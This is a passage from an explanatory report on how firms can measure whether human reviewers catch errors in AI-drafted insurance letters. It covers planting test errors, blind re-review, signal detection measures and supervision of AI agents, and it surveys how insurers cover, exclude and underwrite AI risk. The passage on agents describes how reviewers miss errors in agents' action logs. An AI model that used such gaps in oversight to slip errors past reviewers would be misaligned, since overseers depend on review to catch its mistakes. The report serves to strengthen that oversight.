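When one of these errors comes to light, the reviewer is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this is often unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she writes, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

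A common argument is that people check more carefully if they will be penalized for mistakes. Cooper's statement to the court supports this. He said that since the incident he had either checked every citation himself or used software to compare citations and quotations with their sources. He also promised never again to sign another firm's brief without a full check. He was asking the judge not to sanction him, so he had a reason to promise a lot, but the changes are specific and he reported making some of them before she had fined anyone.

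KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that both the penalties and the number of cases are rising, with one lawyer in Oregon ordered to pay $109,700. The rise in cases does not prove that penalties fail, because the number might have risen faster without them. The typical penalty is also far smaller than the one in Oregon, with a median of $3,000 among American decisions against lawyers where a sum was recorded.

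Liability can improve checking only if the person who bears it is able to check. Judge Robinson seems to have taken this into account. She accepted that Doell's supervisors had put him in a difficult position and did not fine him. She did fine Joe, who led the case and had never looked at the brief, and required him to account for his firm's procedures.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another case, in which the court spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He has little excuse under Elish's argument, because he had the knowledge and the authority to correct the filing.

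It applies much better to a claims handler who has ninety seconds to review each letter. If the insurer disciplined her for approving a mistaken refusal, her colleagues might try to check the policy more often. They would then miss their targets, unless the manager who set the time limit was also accountable for the letter.

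## How a firm can measure its own reviewers

To hold a manager accountable for the time limit she sets, an insurer needs to know how many errors her claims handlers miss under that limit. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor considers human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm (EDPS, 2025). The insurer can show that its oversight meets this definition only by measuring what its reviewers change.

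*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists, or an empirical test to find out whether they detect wrong outputs and override them. The checklist is cheap but can pass a control that doesn't work, while the test needs people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not carry over to another task. The paper suggests combining the two. In the claims department, a checklist could establish whether handlers can open the policy. If they can't, they will miss the endorsement, and the firm doesn't need an experiment to show it.

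### Defining an error and a baseline

The insurer should write down what counts as a material error before anyone sees a result, or its staff will argue about each miss afterwards. In a claims letter, a material error could be any statement or omission that would give the customer the wrong decision or amount, or delay a payment. Two senior handlers can then apply the definition separately to the same fifty letters. If they disagree about many, the definition is too vague to use for judging reviewers.

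Each error also needs a severity class, based on the harm it would do if the letter went out rather than on how obvious it is. The losses in this example are invented.

| Class | Example | Assumed average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A wrong bank reference delays a payment | £50 |
| Serious | The letter leaves out hotel costs that the policy covers | £1,000 |
| Severe | The letter refuses a large claim that the policy covers | £10,000 |

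The model's unedited drafts are the baseline, so the insurer has to save every draft before a handler opens it, along with the final letter and the model version. If the software overwrites the draft, nobody can tell later whether the handler fixed an error or introduced one.

It also helps to decide in advance what result would lead to a change. For example, the insurer could commit to dropping the ninety-second limit if handlers catch fewer than 80% of severe errors. A manager who sees the result before setting a threshold may find reasons to be satisfied with 60%.

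### Measures that mislead

Most firms already track override rates, review times and completed sign-offs, but none of these measures how many errors the reviewers stop.

An override rate of 2% can result from either an excellent model with attentive handlers or a poor model with inattentive ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors can grow. Setting a target for the override rate makes it even less informative, because a handler who must change 5% of letters can do so with trivial edits, such as moving commas.

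A sign-off rate of 100% shows only that every letter passed through the approval screen. Review time is slightly more useful because a very short time can rule out a proper check, but a long one doesn't show that the handler opened the policy.

The insurer should keep collecting these figures as warning signs. If the override rate halves in the week after a model update, the model may have improved or the handlers may be checking less carefully, and a test could show which.

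### Planting errors in live work

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with false threats. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). When the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. If she doesn't respond to a planted threat in time, the machine displays a message that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

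Buser's team analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the false threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. But screeners found a larger share of the false threats than of the auditors' items, so their scores overstated the share of real threats they would catch.

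Forensic laboratories offer a closer precedent for paperwork. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes mock cases into its analysts' normal workload. Test requests reach analysts through case managers, who can disguise where a case came from. The laboratory did this without substantially increasing its budget, but smaller laboratories without dedicated quality staff would find it difficult, according to the article. Between September 2015 and July 2018, the laboratory submitted 317 blind blood alcohol cases, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol, so the test could also reveal false positives.

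A claims department could proceed as follows:

1. Copy a closed claim, replace the customer's details, and have two experts decide separately what the letter should say.
2. Keep the agreed letter as a reference and make one known change, preferably an error that the model has really made before.
3. Put the faulty letter in an ordinary handler's queue, and put some correct test letters in other handlers' queues.
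4. When the handler approves or edits the letter, stop it from leaving the building, tell her the result, and record whether the error has gone and whether she introduced another.

The first two steps follow a protocol for testing judgement of AI answers in science, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026). *Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing people given neutral instructions with people who know they are auditing. If handlers catch 40% of errors in their ordinary queue and 80% when a manager asks them to look for mistakes, they have the skill to catch more errors but are not using it in their ordinary work.

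A planted error could reach a customer, so every test claim should carry a postal address and bank account that belong to the insurer. The software that sends letters and payments should also refuse any reference number on the test list, even if the handler approves the letter or payment. Somebody should test this block with a harmless letter first, then check the day's post against the list every evening. The insurer also has to keep test claims out of its complaints figures, its real claim files and the examples it gives the model. It could instead alter drafts on live claims, as airports do with live bags, and restore the correct draft for a second review. That would be cheaper and more realistic, but one software fault could send a real customer a wrongful refusal.

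The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. Handlers should likewise know that tests occur, though not when.

#### How many errors to plant

If handlers correct all 29 planted errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that they catch more than 90% of such errors. With a catch rate of exactly 90%, they would correct all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times). Showing a catch rate above 95% with the same confidence requires 59 planted errors and no misses. A single miss raises the number needed for the 90% claim from 29 to 46.

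Auditors use the same arithmetic to estimate, from a sample, how often staff failed to carry out a control (a "deviation"). The limits in this table come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, with missed errors in place of deviations.

| Planted errors | Missed | Catch rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 90.4% |
| 60 | 0 | 95.1% |
| 60 | 3 | 87.5% |
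| 100 | 4 | 91.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 83.6% |

A small test can also expose a weak control. If handlers catch 12 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 23% and 59%. That range is wide, but even at the top of it handlers would miss 41% of errors, which is too many for a reliable safeguard.

These limits hold only for errors like the ones planted. If all 59 are wrong sums, the test doesn't measure how well handlers catch errors about endorsements. The limits also describe the department as a whole, and judging one handler takes far more tests. Buser and colleagues found that, when the images were hard enough, about 100 fake threat images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, which took 214 images on average.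 An insurer that plants 200 errors a year among ten handlers has only 20 for each, so it should not discipline or reward anybody based on the result.

Suppose a specialist at £50 an hour takes an hour to build each test letter, and a handler takes 15 minutes to review it, which costs £7.50. A hundred letters with planted errors then cost about £5,750, not counting the correct test letters and the work on the sending software.

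Reviewers may also come to recognize the planted errors. At the airport, the average score rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep handlers more alert. In Department B, 200 planted letters a year would triple the number of faulty drafts. The possible gain in alertness is a good reason to keep planting letters, but if the insurer stopped, the measured catch rate would no longer apply.

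### Checking a random sample again

To measure how often the model makes mistakes, an expert has to recheck real letters chosen at random from all of them, not just from those that drew complaints. Planted errors cannot show this rate.

The expert should not know what the handler decided. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced the same rule for firearms evidence, where a second analyst examines an item without knowing the first analyst's findings. In the claims department, the expert reads the file and policy, writes down the right decision, and only then sees the draft and the final letter, both unlabelled. Comparing the expert's decision with the two documents gives the error prevalence, the catch rate, the false correction rate and the residual error rate from ordinary work.

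The residual error rate is the easiest of these to estimate. If the expert finds four wrong letters in a random sample of 100, the true rate is below 9.0% with 95% confidence, according to the auditors' table. The catch rate needs a much larger sample, because only the faulty drafts count towards it. About 25 of 500 letters from Department A would have had faulty drafts. If handlers had corrected ten of them, the estimate would be 40%, with an interval from 21% to 61%. Checking those 500 letters would cost about £8,300, at 20 minutes a letter and £50 an hour.

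*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for the research work that AI systems do inside AI companies. For randomly chosen outputs, a company would record the kind of human review, how much AI helped with that review, how severe any defects were and how long they took to find. An insurer would also benefit from recording the delay, because a customer can still book a hotel if the insurer corrects its letter the next morning.

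The main weakness of re-review is that the expert can miss errors too. If she also overlooks endorsements on badly scanned pages, she will mark the wrongful refusal as correct, and the measured catch rate will be too high. Giving her the model's reasoning would make this worse. Re-review also happens after the insurer has sent the letter, so it has to be ready to write to customers and correct any errors she finds.

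### Estimating what two reviewers both miss

Two experts can estimate how many errors they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of a fish population. They mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Both experts check the same letters without talking to each other. Say that one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second expert found 18 of the first expert's 30 errors, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, her 24 imply a total of 40. More generally, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

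30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), which leaves four of the 40 that both missed. The handlers' catch rate should then be out of 40 instead of 36.

The estimate assumes that an error one expert misses is no harder than average for the other to find, but usually it is harder. If the same letters contained ten more errors, all on pages scanned too badly for either expert to read, neither list would change. The formula would still give 40, but the true total would be 50 and the experts would have missed 14. Any kind of error that both experts tend to miss makes the estimate too low, because their lists overlap more than they would if the experts missed errors independently. The estimate is too high when the experts concentrate on different things. If one checks sums and the other checks exclusions, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly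 overestimate the number of errors.

Choosing experts with different training but the same instructions helps somewhat. It also helps to plant a few errors that both are likely to overlook. A third person has to confirm that each reported error is real, because false alarms seldom appear on both lists and so inflate the total. The method doubles the cost of re-review, so the insurer might use it on 200 letters once a year and treat the result as a minimum.

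### Sending some letters without review

The insurer can also assign letters at random to review or no review. It must send some letters unreviewed to learn whether review reduces complaints, repeat phone calls and reopened claims, or merely delays payment by two days. Random assignment is less useful for measuring the letters' accuracy, because the saved drafts already show what customers would have received without review.

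The insurer should let randomly chosen letters skip review only where an error would do little harm and the customer could easily put it right, such as letters about full payments below £500. It should exclude refusals, letters to vulnerable customers and any decision that the law requires a person to make. The software assigns each draft at random as soon as it appears, so that handlers can't move doubtful letters into the reviewed group. Within a few days, an expert who doesn't know which letters were reviewed checks a sample from both groups, and the insurer corrects the errors she finds. The insurer should also decide beforehand how many errors would end the experiment.

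Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. In Department A, review cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by comparing the two groups, the insurer would need about 6,100 letters in each, more than the department sends in a year. Detecting a reduction from 5% to 3% would take about 1,500 in each. Comparing drafts with final letters in the reviewed group takes fewer letters, because each one is compared with its own draft.

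The insurer can't use the result to justify ending the review of refusals, because the experiment didn't include them. If the insurer isn't willing to send anything unreviewed, it can randomise the kind of review instead, and have half the handlers decide each claim from the file before they open the draft.

### Separating skill from caution

The test set should include correct letters as well as letters with planted errors. Otherwise the insurer can't tell a good reviewer from a handler who catches every planted error by objecting to every letter.

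Signal detection theory uses the two results to calculate separate measures of sensitivity and response threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in AI output. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty outputs from correct ones. The response threshold, which they call response bias, is how much evidence of an error a person needs before reporting it.

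OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives an example in which two people try to recognise faces. The first recognises 84% of the faces he has seen before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. They have the same sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell old faces from new ones, and differ only in how readily they say yes. Yet the second person would score higher on a test with only old faces, and the first would score higher on a simple average of correct answers (84% against 74%).

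The calculation needs a hit rate H, the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm rate F, the share of correct outputs that she flags. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For example, *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 1.13 and c is about 0.72. A d′ of zero would mean that the experts could not tell faulty ratings from correct ones. A c of zero would mean that they set their threshold for objecting midway between the typical correct rating and the typical faulty one. A c of 0.72 means that they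 objected only when the evidence was fairly strong.

If the experts moved their threshold to the midpoint without getting better at the task, they would flag about 71% of the errors and 29% of the correct ratings. In a department with 10,000 letters, 500 of them faulty, the same shift would lead handlers to flag about 140 more faulty letters and nearly 1,800 more correct ones. Not all of those 1,800 would become false corrections, because a handler who doubts a letter can check the policy and leave the letter unchanged, but these checks would take time from other work.

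Low sensitivity and a high threshold need different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that stop people from noticing the signs of an error, including a badly designed screen, too little time and gaps in training. An insurer whose handlers have low sensitivity should check for these problems first. Handlers who can spot errors but rarely object may be under pressure from a target for letters per hour or a manager who dislikes delays.

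The formulas assume that the evidence for faulty and for correct outputs follows two normal curves of equal width, and a firm cannot confirm this from one pair of rates. They also fail if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The reviewers' d′ depends on which errors the testers plant. The experts in the teaching experiment caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so a firm can raise d′ by making the test easier. For most purposes, the two rates as plain percentages, broken down by type of error, will be enough.

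### Weighting errors by the loss they cause

An average catch rate can hide a low catch rate for the most serious errors. This table divides Department A's 500 faulty drafts into the three severity classes, with invented catch rates that still average 40%.

| Class | Faulty drafts a year | Corrected | Loss without review | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 400 | 180 | £20,000 | £9,000 |
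| Serious | 80 | 16 | £80,000 | £16,000 |
| Severe | 20 | 4 | £200,000 | £40,000 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | £300,000 | £65,000 |

The handlers correct 40% of the errors but prevent only 22% of the loss. Reviewing all 10,000 letters costs £75,000, at £7.50 for each 15-minute check. That is more than the review saves, even before counting the correct letters that handlers spoil. Catching 12 of the 20 severe errors instead of four would save another £80,000, compared with £11,000 for catching every minor error.

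Severe errors are too rare to measure by re-review, because a random sample of 500 letters would contain about one. The insurer therefore has to plant them at a higher rate than they occur naturally, calculate a separate catch rate for each class of error, and apply those rates to the mix of errors in real drafts.

The weights are guesses. An insurer should repeat the calculation with the severe loss halved and doubled to see whether its decision changes. It should also report the unweighted figures, so that nobody can improve the result by quietly moving an error into a milder class. An underwriter will need both the repeated calculations and the unweighted figures to rely on the catch rate.

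### When to measure again

A catch rate applies only to the model, workload and group of reviewers it was measured on. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often firms should repeat their tests, and whether a system update or a change of staff should trigger a retest. It seems sensible to retest at least once a year, and after any change that could affect the errors the model makes or how closely reviewers look for them.

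The clearest reason to repeat the test is a new model. It makes fewer or different errors, so the old planted errors may no longer resemble the ones reviewers see. The insurer can keep half of the old test letters, so that results from before and after the change are comparable, and build the rest from the new model's mistakes. It would need about 100 planted errors before the change and 100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%.

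Naito argues that proper review is possible only if the number of items, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the reviewers' available hours. Department A's 10,000 letters need 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. If the volume grows to 15,000 and nobody hires more handlers, each letter gets ten minutes. Naito's model is an untested hypothesis, but the paper cites a study of patent examiners that fits it. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. An insurer could retest its reviewers whenever letters per handler rise by 20%, although any such threshold is arbitrary.

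### When an agent takes many actions

Suppose the insurer replaces the drafting system with an agent that reads the file, records the cause of the damage, books a hotel, pays the customer and writes the letter. A handler who reads only the letter cannot tell whether the agent actually booked the hotel. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they run.

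The insurer then has to measure whole tasks as well as single actions. If an agent takes 20 actions on a claim and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of claims will contain at least one error. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they often are not. If the agent wrongly records gradual damage at its third action, the refusal, the payment and the letter may all be wrong as a result. If a supervisor corrects all three, the insurer should count them as one error. Otherwise the people who notice a mistake late will appear to catch more than those who stop it early.

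*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests measures that suit this kind of work, including whether the agent keeps and reuses a wrong fact, which later events depend on that fact, how long detection takes, and what harm remains after someone restores the system. For the claims department, the most useful is probably the share of errors that a supervisor stops before an irreversible action, such as a payment. The insurer can measure this by planting a wrong fact early in a task, on a copy of the system that has no connection to the bank.

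The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A firm that chose between them on accuracy alone could have a third more work to review.

Supervisors of an AI agent often get a log of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people who read a long log missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An insurer choosing between two displays should therefore plant the same errors in each and compare the share that reviewers catch.

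## What insurers now cover, exclude and ask

When reviewers miss an error, the firm may expect its own insurance to pay for the damage. If the customer with the burst pipe sues the home insurer over the wrongful refusal, the insurer would probably claim on its errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which covers financial losses that a firm's professional mistakes cause others. Whether that policy pays could depend on its wording on AI, and many policies do not mention AI.

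### Silent AI cover

*Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), an article for the broker WTW, describes most cover for AI risks as silent AI cover, insurance that may pay for an AI-related loss because the policy does not mention AI.

The home insurer would have a reasonable case, because sending a wrong refusal is a professional mistake whether a handler or a language model wrote the letter. But the liability insurer probably never priced the risk that a model would repeat one mistake in hundreds of letters, so it has a motive to dispute the claim.

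For other losses, it is harder to tell which policy applies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background, and that each can involve a different policy. For example, employees of the engineering firm Arup approved a transfer of about £20 million during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. A firm with a deepfake endorsement might recover the cost of responding to such a fraud, but recovering the stolen money would depend on the wording of its crime policy.

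Nobody knows how much silent cover exists. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), in a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that it makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. AIUC sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

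RAND, an American research institute, has less commercial interest. Its *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) compares AI incidents, lawsuits and state laws with the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators, and describes the market as fragmented. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026), published two days later, appears to report on the same study. According to the article, the think-tank warned brokers that policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI could lead to disputed claims in cyber, errors and omissions (E&O) and third-party cover, and that there is no clear market standard yet.

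### The new exclusions

Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI from policies that previously didn't mention it. Verisk's ISO unit writes the standard policy forms that most American commercial insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three endorsements that insurers can add to general liability cover, which pays mainly for injuries to other people and damage to their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of each.

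| Endorsement | Part of the cover it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

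"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some kinds of copyright infringement in advertisements. "Products and completed operations" concerns harm from goods a firm has sold or work it has finished.

None of the three makes much difference to the burst pipe letter, because the customer's loss is financial and general liability insurance would not normally have covered it. But if the model wrongly described the customer as a fraudster and the handler sent copies of the letter to other people, that could be defamation, and either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove the cover for it.

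The handler's approval might not restore the cover. According to a National Law Review article, "arising out of" is a broad phrase, and AI may not need to be the only cause of a loss for the exclusion to apply. The liability insurer could argue that the defamation arose out of generative AI because a model wrote the sentence, and the firm could reply that it arose from the handler's decision to send it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there is no leading case yet on how courts will read the AI exclusions. A firm therefore can't assume that human review will prevent an exclusion from applying.

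WR Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion matters more to banks, insurers and law firms because it applies to E&O policies and to policies covering directors and pension fund managers. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI. According to Insurance Journal, it also excludes claims over a policyholder's AI procedures and claims that the policyholder failed to identify content someone else produced with AI.

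The exclusion therefore covers some failures of human review as well as the AI's own errors. An insurer might use it to refuse to cover a lawyer like David Cooper, who signed another firm's brief in the Lexos case without noticing ChatGPT's invented citations.

AIG and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. It presented the filing as a way to keep the option of using them later.

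AIG's statement is a reason to be careful with counts of filings. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, an average of about 48 per state. One insurer may file the same exclusion in many states and then add it to few policies or none. The article describes the rollout so far as limited. By November, however, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

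Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO endorsements, did not know how many insurers were using them. He argues that exclusions also help policyholders, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the firm at all. McMullin expects insurers to adopt them quickly in most kinds of cover, but thinks some will hold back because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. Others may charge extra for the risk instead.

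Human review would not prevent all the claims that worry these insurers. A study by the broker Gallagher, quoted in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims together made up about 23% of the cases it studied. A handler who checks a letter against the policy will not notice that a sentence infringes someone's copyright, and no one can tell from the output whether the model infringes a patent. RAND also found that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property, although misinformation was the most common kind of incident.

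### Policies written for AI errors

Other insurers sell cover that expressly includes AI errors. Leung and colleagues list 14 such products and endorsements, along with six kinds of older policy and six sets of exclusions. They recorded each item's position on 55 threats, such as invented facts and deepfake fraud. Of the positions they found, 53% were claims of cover, 27% were silence and 20% were exclusions. They treat 53% as an upper limit because they relied mostly on public descriptions rather than policy wordings, and counted an advertisement that mentioned hallucination as a claim to cover it. The figure also does not measure how many policies insurers have sold.

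The table shows five of the products as Leung's team, *The coverage gap* and an article published by Newsmax describe them.

| Product | What it pays for | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A supplier's guarantee to its customers that its AI will perform as promised | Limits of up to $50 million |
| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for AI errors, including hallucinations | Tests of the model first; limits of up to $25 million |
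| AIUC AI Liability | Liability for failures of AI agents | Audit against AIUC's own standard; limits of up to $50 million |
| HSB AI Liability | Bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by AI | For small and medium-sized businesses |
| QBE endorsement | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Firm must show that it complies with the Act's governance framework |

HSB, part of Munich Re, covers the same three kinds of harm that CG 40 47 excludes. Its published examples include a chatbot's installation guide that leads to water damage, but none resembles a wrongful refusal. The broker Founder Shield comes closer to covering one, because it adds "AI malfunction and hallucination" to professional services policies that cover clients' losses.

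Human review affects these products differently. A performance guarantee concerns the model. Suppose a software supplier guarantees that 97% of its drafts will be free of material errors, and only 95% are. Depending on how the contract measures performance, the guarantee could pay even if the handlers corrected every faulty draft, so its insurer may have no direct interest in the reviewers' work. A liability policy pays only if an error harms somebody who then makes a claim, so a liability insurer has a direct interest in the share of errors that reviewers catch.

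The tests insurers run before offering cover mostly concern the model, too. Armilla looks for vulnerabilities in the model and assesses the firm's risk management against international standards. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are. Such tests estimate p, the error prevalence in the residual error formula, but not c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. A liability insurer that knows only p could charge the same premium to two claims departments with the same p, even if one catches 80% of its model's errors and the other catches 20% and so sends out four times as many.

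Specialist insurers also refuse to cover some uses. Armilla avoids medical diagnosis and mental health applications, so a hospital that relies on doctors to check an AI system's diagnoses would need another insurer. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A claims department with such a policy may lose cover if it replaces its model mid-year without telling the insurer. Bloomberg Law also warns that other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. This exclusion could apply to most language models if an insurer applied it strictly.

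Employees' use of AI without permission is harder to insure. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covered it, and several exclusions that would apply to it. Such use is also difficult to review, because a colleague who doesn't know that AI wrote a passage has no particular reason to look up its citations.

Analysts disagree about whether AI errors are insurable. Leung's team judged that hallucination meets all six of its criteria for insurability, including that losses are random, independent and possible to estimate. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of nine similar criteria and strained five more. The assessments may differ partly because Leung's team scored one kind of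 error and treated the failure of a widely used model separately. If hundreds of firms draft letters with the same model and an update makes it overlook endorsements, their reviewers will all face the same new error in the same week, and the firms' losses will not be independent.

### What insurers ask about human review

Some insurers ask fairly detailed questions about human review, while others ask none. On one application form, Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. Neither question mentions human review, and the form does not meaningfully define AI.

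WTW's *Insuring the AI age* (2025) gives "Is there human override?" as an example of the more detailed questions that may appear on applications. It also says that underwriters generally support having a human in the loop for critical AI decisions. The home insurer could truthfully answer yes to the override question, because its handlers can reject any draft, however little time they have to read it.

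Other accounts suggest that some underwriters want more than a yes-or-no answer. On the law firm Slaughter and May's blog, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that professional liability underwriters have begun sending questionnaires about acceptable use policies, staff training and human-in-the-loop protocols. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*, insurers look for strong audit trails and for a person who can override a model that drifts from its purpose. Unlike a protocol, which shows only how the review is designed, an audit trail could show how the review works in practice if it records more than approvals.

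Chubb, a large insurer, publishes questions for brokers to discuss with clients, including what level of board oversight and governance evidence insurers expect. That question concerns the directors rather than the person who reads the letters, but the two are connected. The National Law Review article suggests that shareholders or customers could sue directors for relying on automated decisions without appropriate human review.

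Insurers' most specific published preference comes from the insurance of company acquisitions, where lawyers may have to read thousands of similar contracts. Marsh's *AI in due diligence* reports that insurers generally support using AI if people first read the template contracts. The AI tool then compares every contract with the template and reports only the exceptions, so these insurers accept that nobody will read most of the contracts. This arrangement suits documents that should be nearly identical, but claims files vary much more.

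Human review can also become an indirect condition of cover. QBE requires compliance with the AI Act's governance framework, which may include the Act's human oversight duties. Because those duties do not apply yet, it is unclear how much oversight a firm must demonstrate now. Willis' *Leaders must move from caution to control as AI reshapes risk* (2026) describes a wider trend of insurers tying express AI cover to stronger governance and controls.

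These questions cover whether a firm has reviewers, what rules they follow and what powers they have, but not what share of errors they catch.

The broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions by AI agents could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards lose their effectiveness (Snape, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, November 2026). Sarah Breeden made a similar point, that nobody can realistically approve every action an agent takes.

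Lockton's reinsurance business had already published a report with Armilla in February on why AI systems are difficult to fit into existing kinds of insurance. Lockton Re (2026) calls for a clearer classification of AI risks. Armilla's Phil Dawson told Newsmax that the purpose of advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight. He mentioned a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy. Both Lockton and Armilla earn money when firms buy new cover, but the property firm's experience suggests that the difficulty is real.

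### The precedent of cyber insurance

Insurers faced a similar problem with computer attacks. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused large losses under property policies that did not mention cyber risks, and insurers disputed some of the claims. Lloyd's of London then required its property insurers to state whether they covered cyber losses. Specialist cyber insurance also grew, and its underwriters began to ask detailed questions about security controls.

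One of those controls was multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Like human review, it is easy to claim on a form and can vary a lot in practice. A company might require the code for email but not for the administrator accounts that control its servers.

In 2023, researchers at Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, tested whether answers to such questions predicted losses. They matched organisations' security questionnaires with records of cyber claims. Multi-factor authentication made a clear difference only where an organisation used it for all critical and sensitive data, all remote access and all administrator accounts. Those organisations were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Automated hardening, which uses software to apply secure settings to servers and other equipment,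 had the strongest association, and organisations that used it were about six times less likely to have an incident.

The study does not prove that these controls prevented the attacks. Companies that protect every account may also be better at other parts of security, and the questionnaire answers were self-reported. Still, the study gave underwriters a reason to ask how widely a company used a control, as well as whether it had one.

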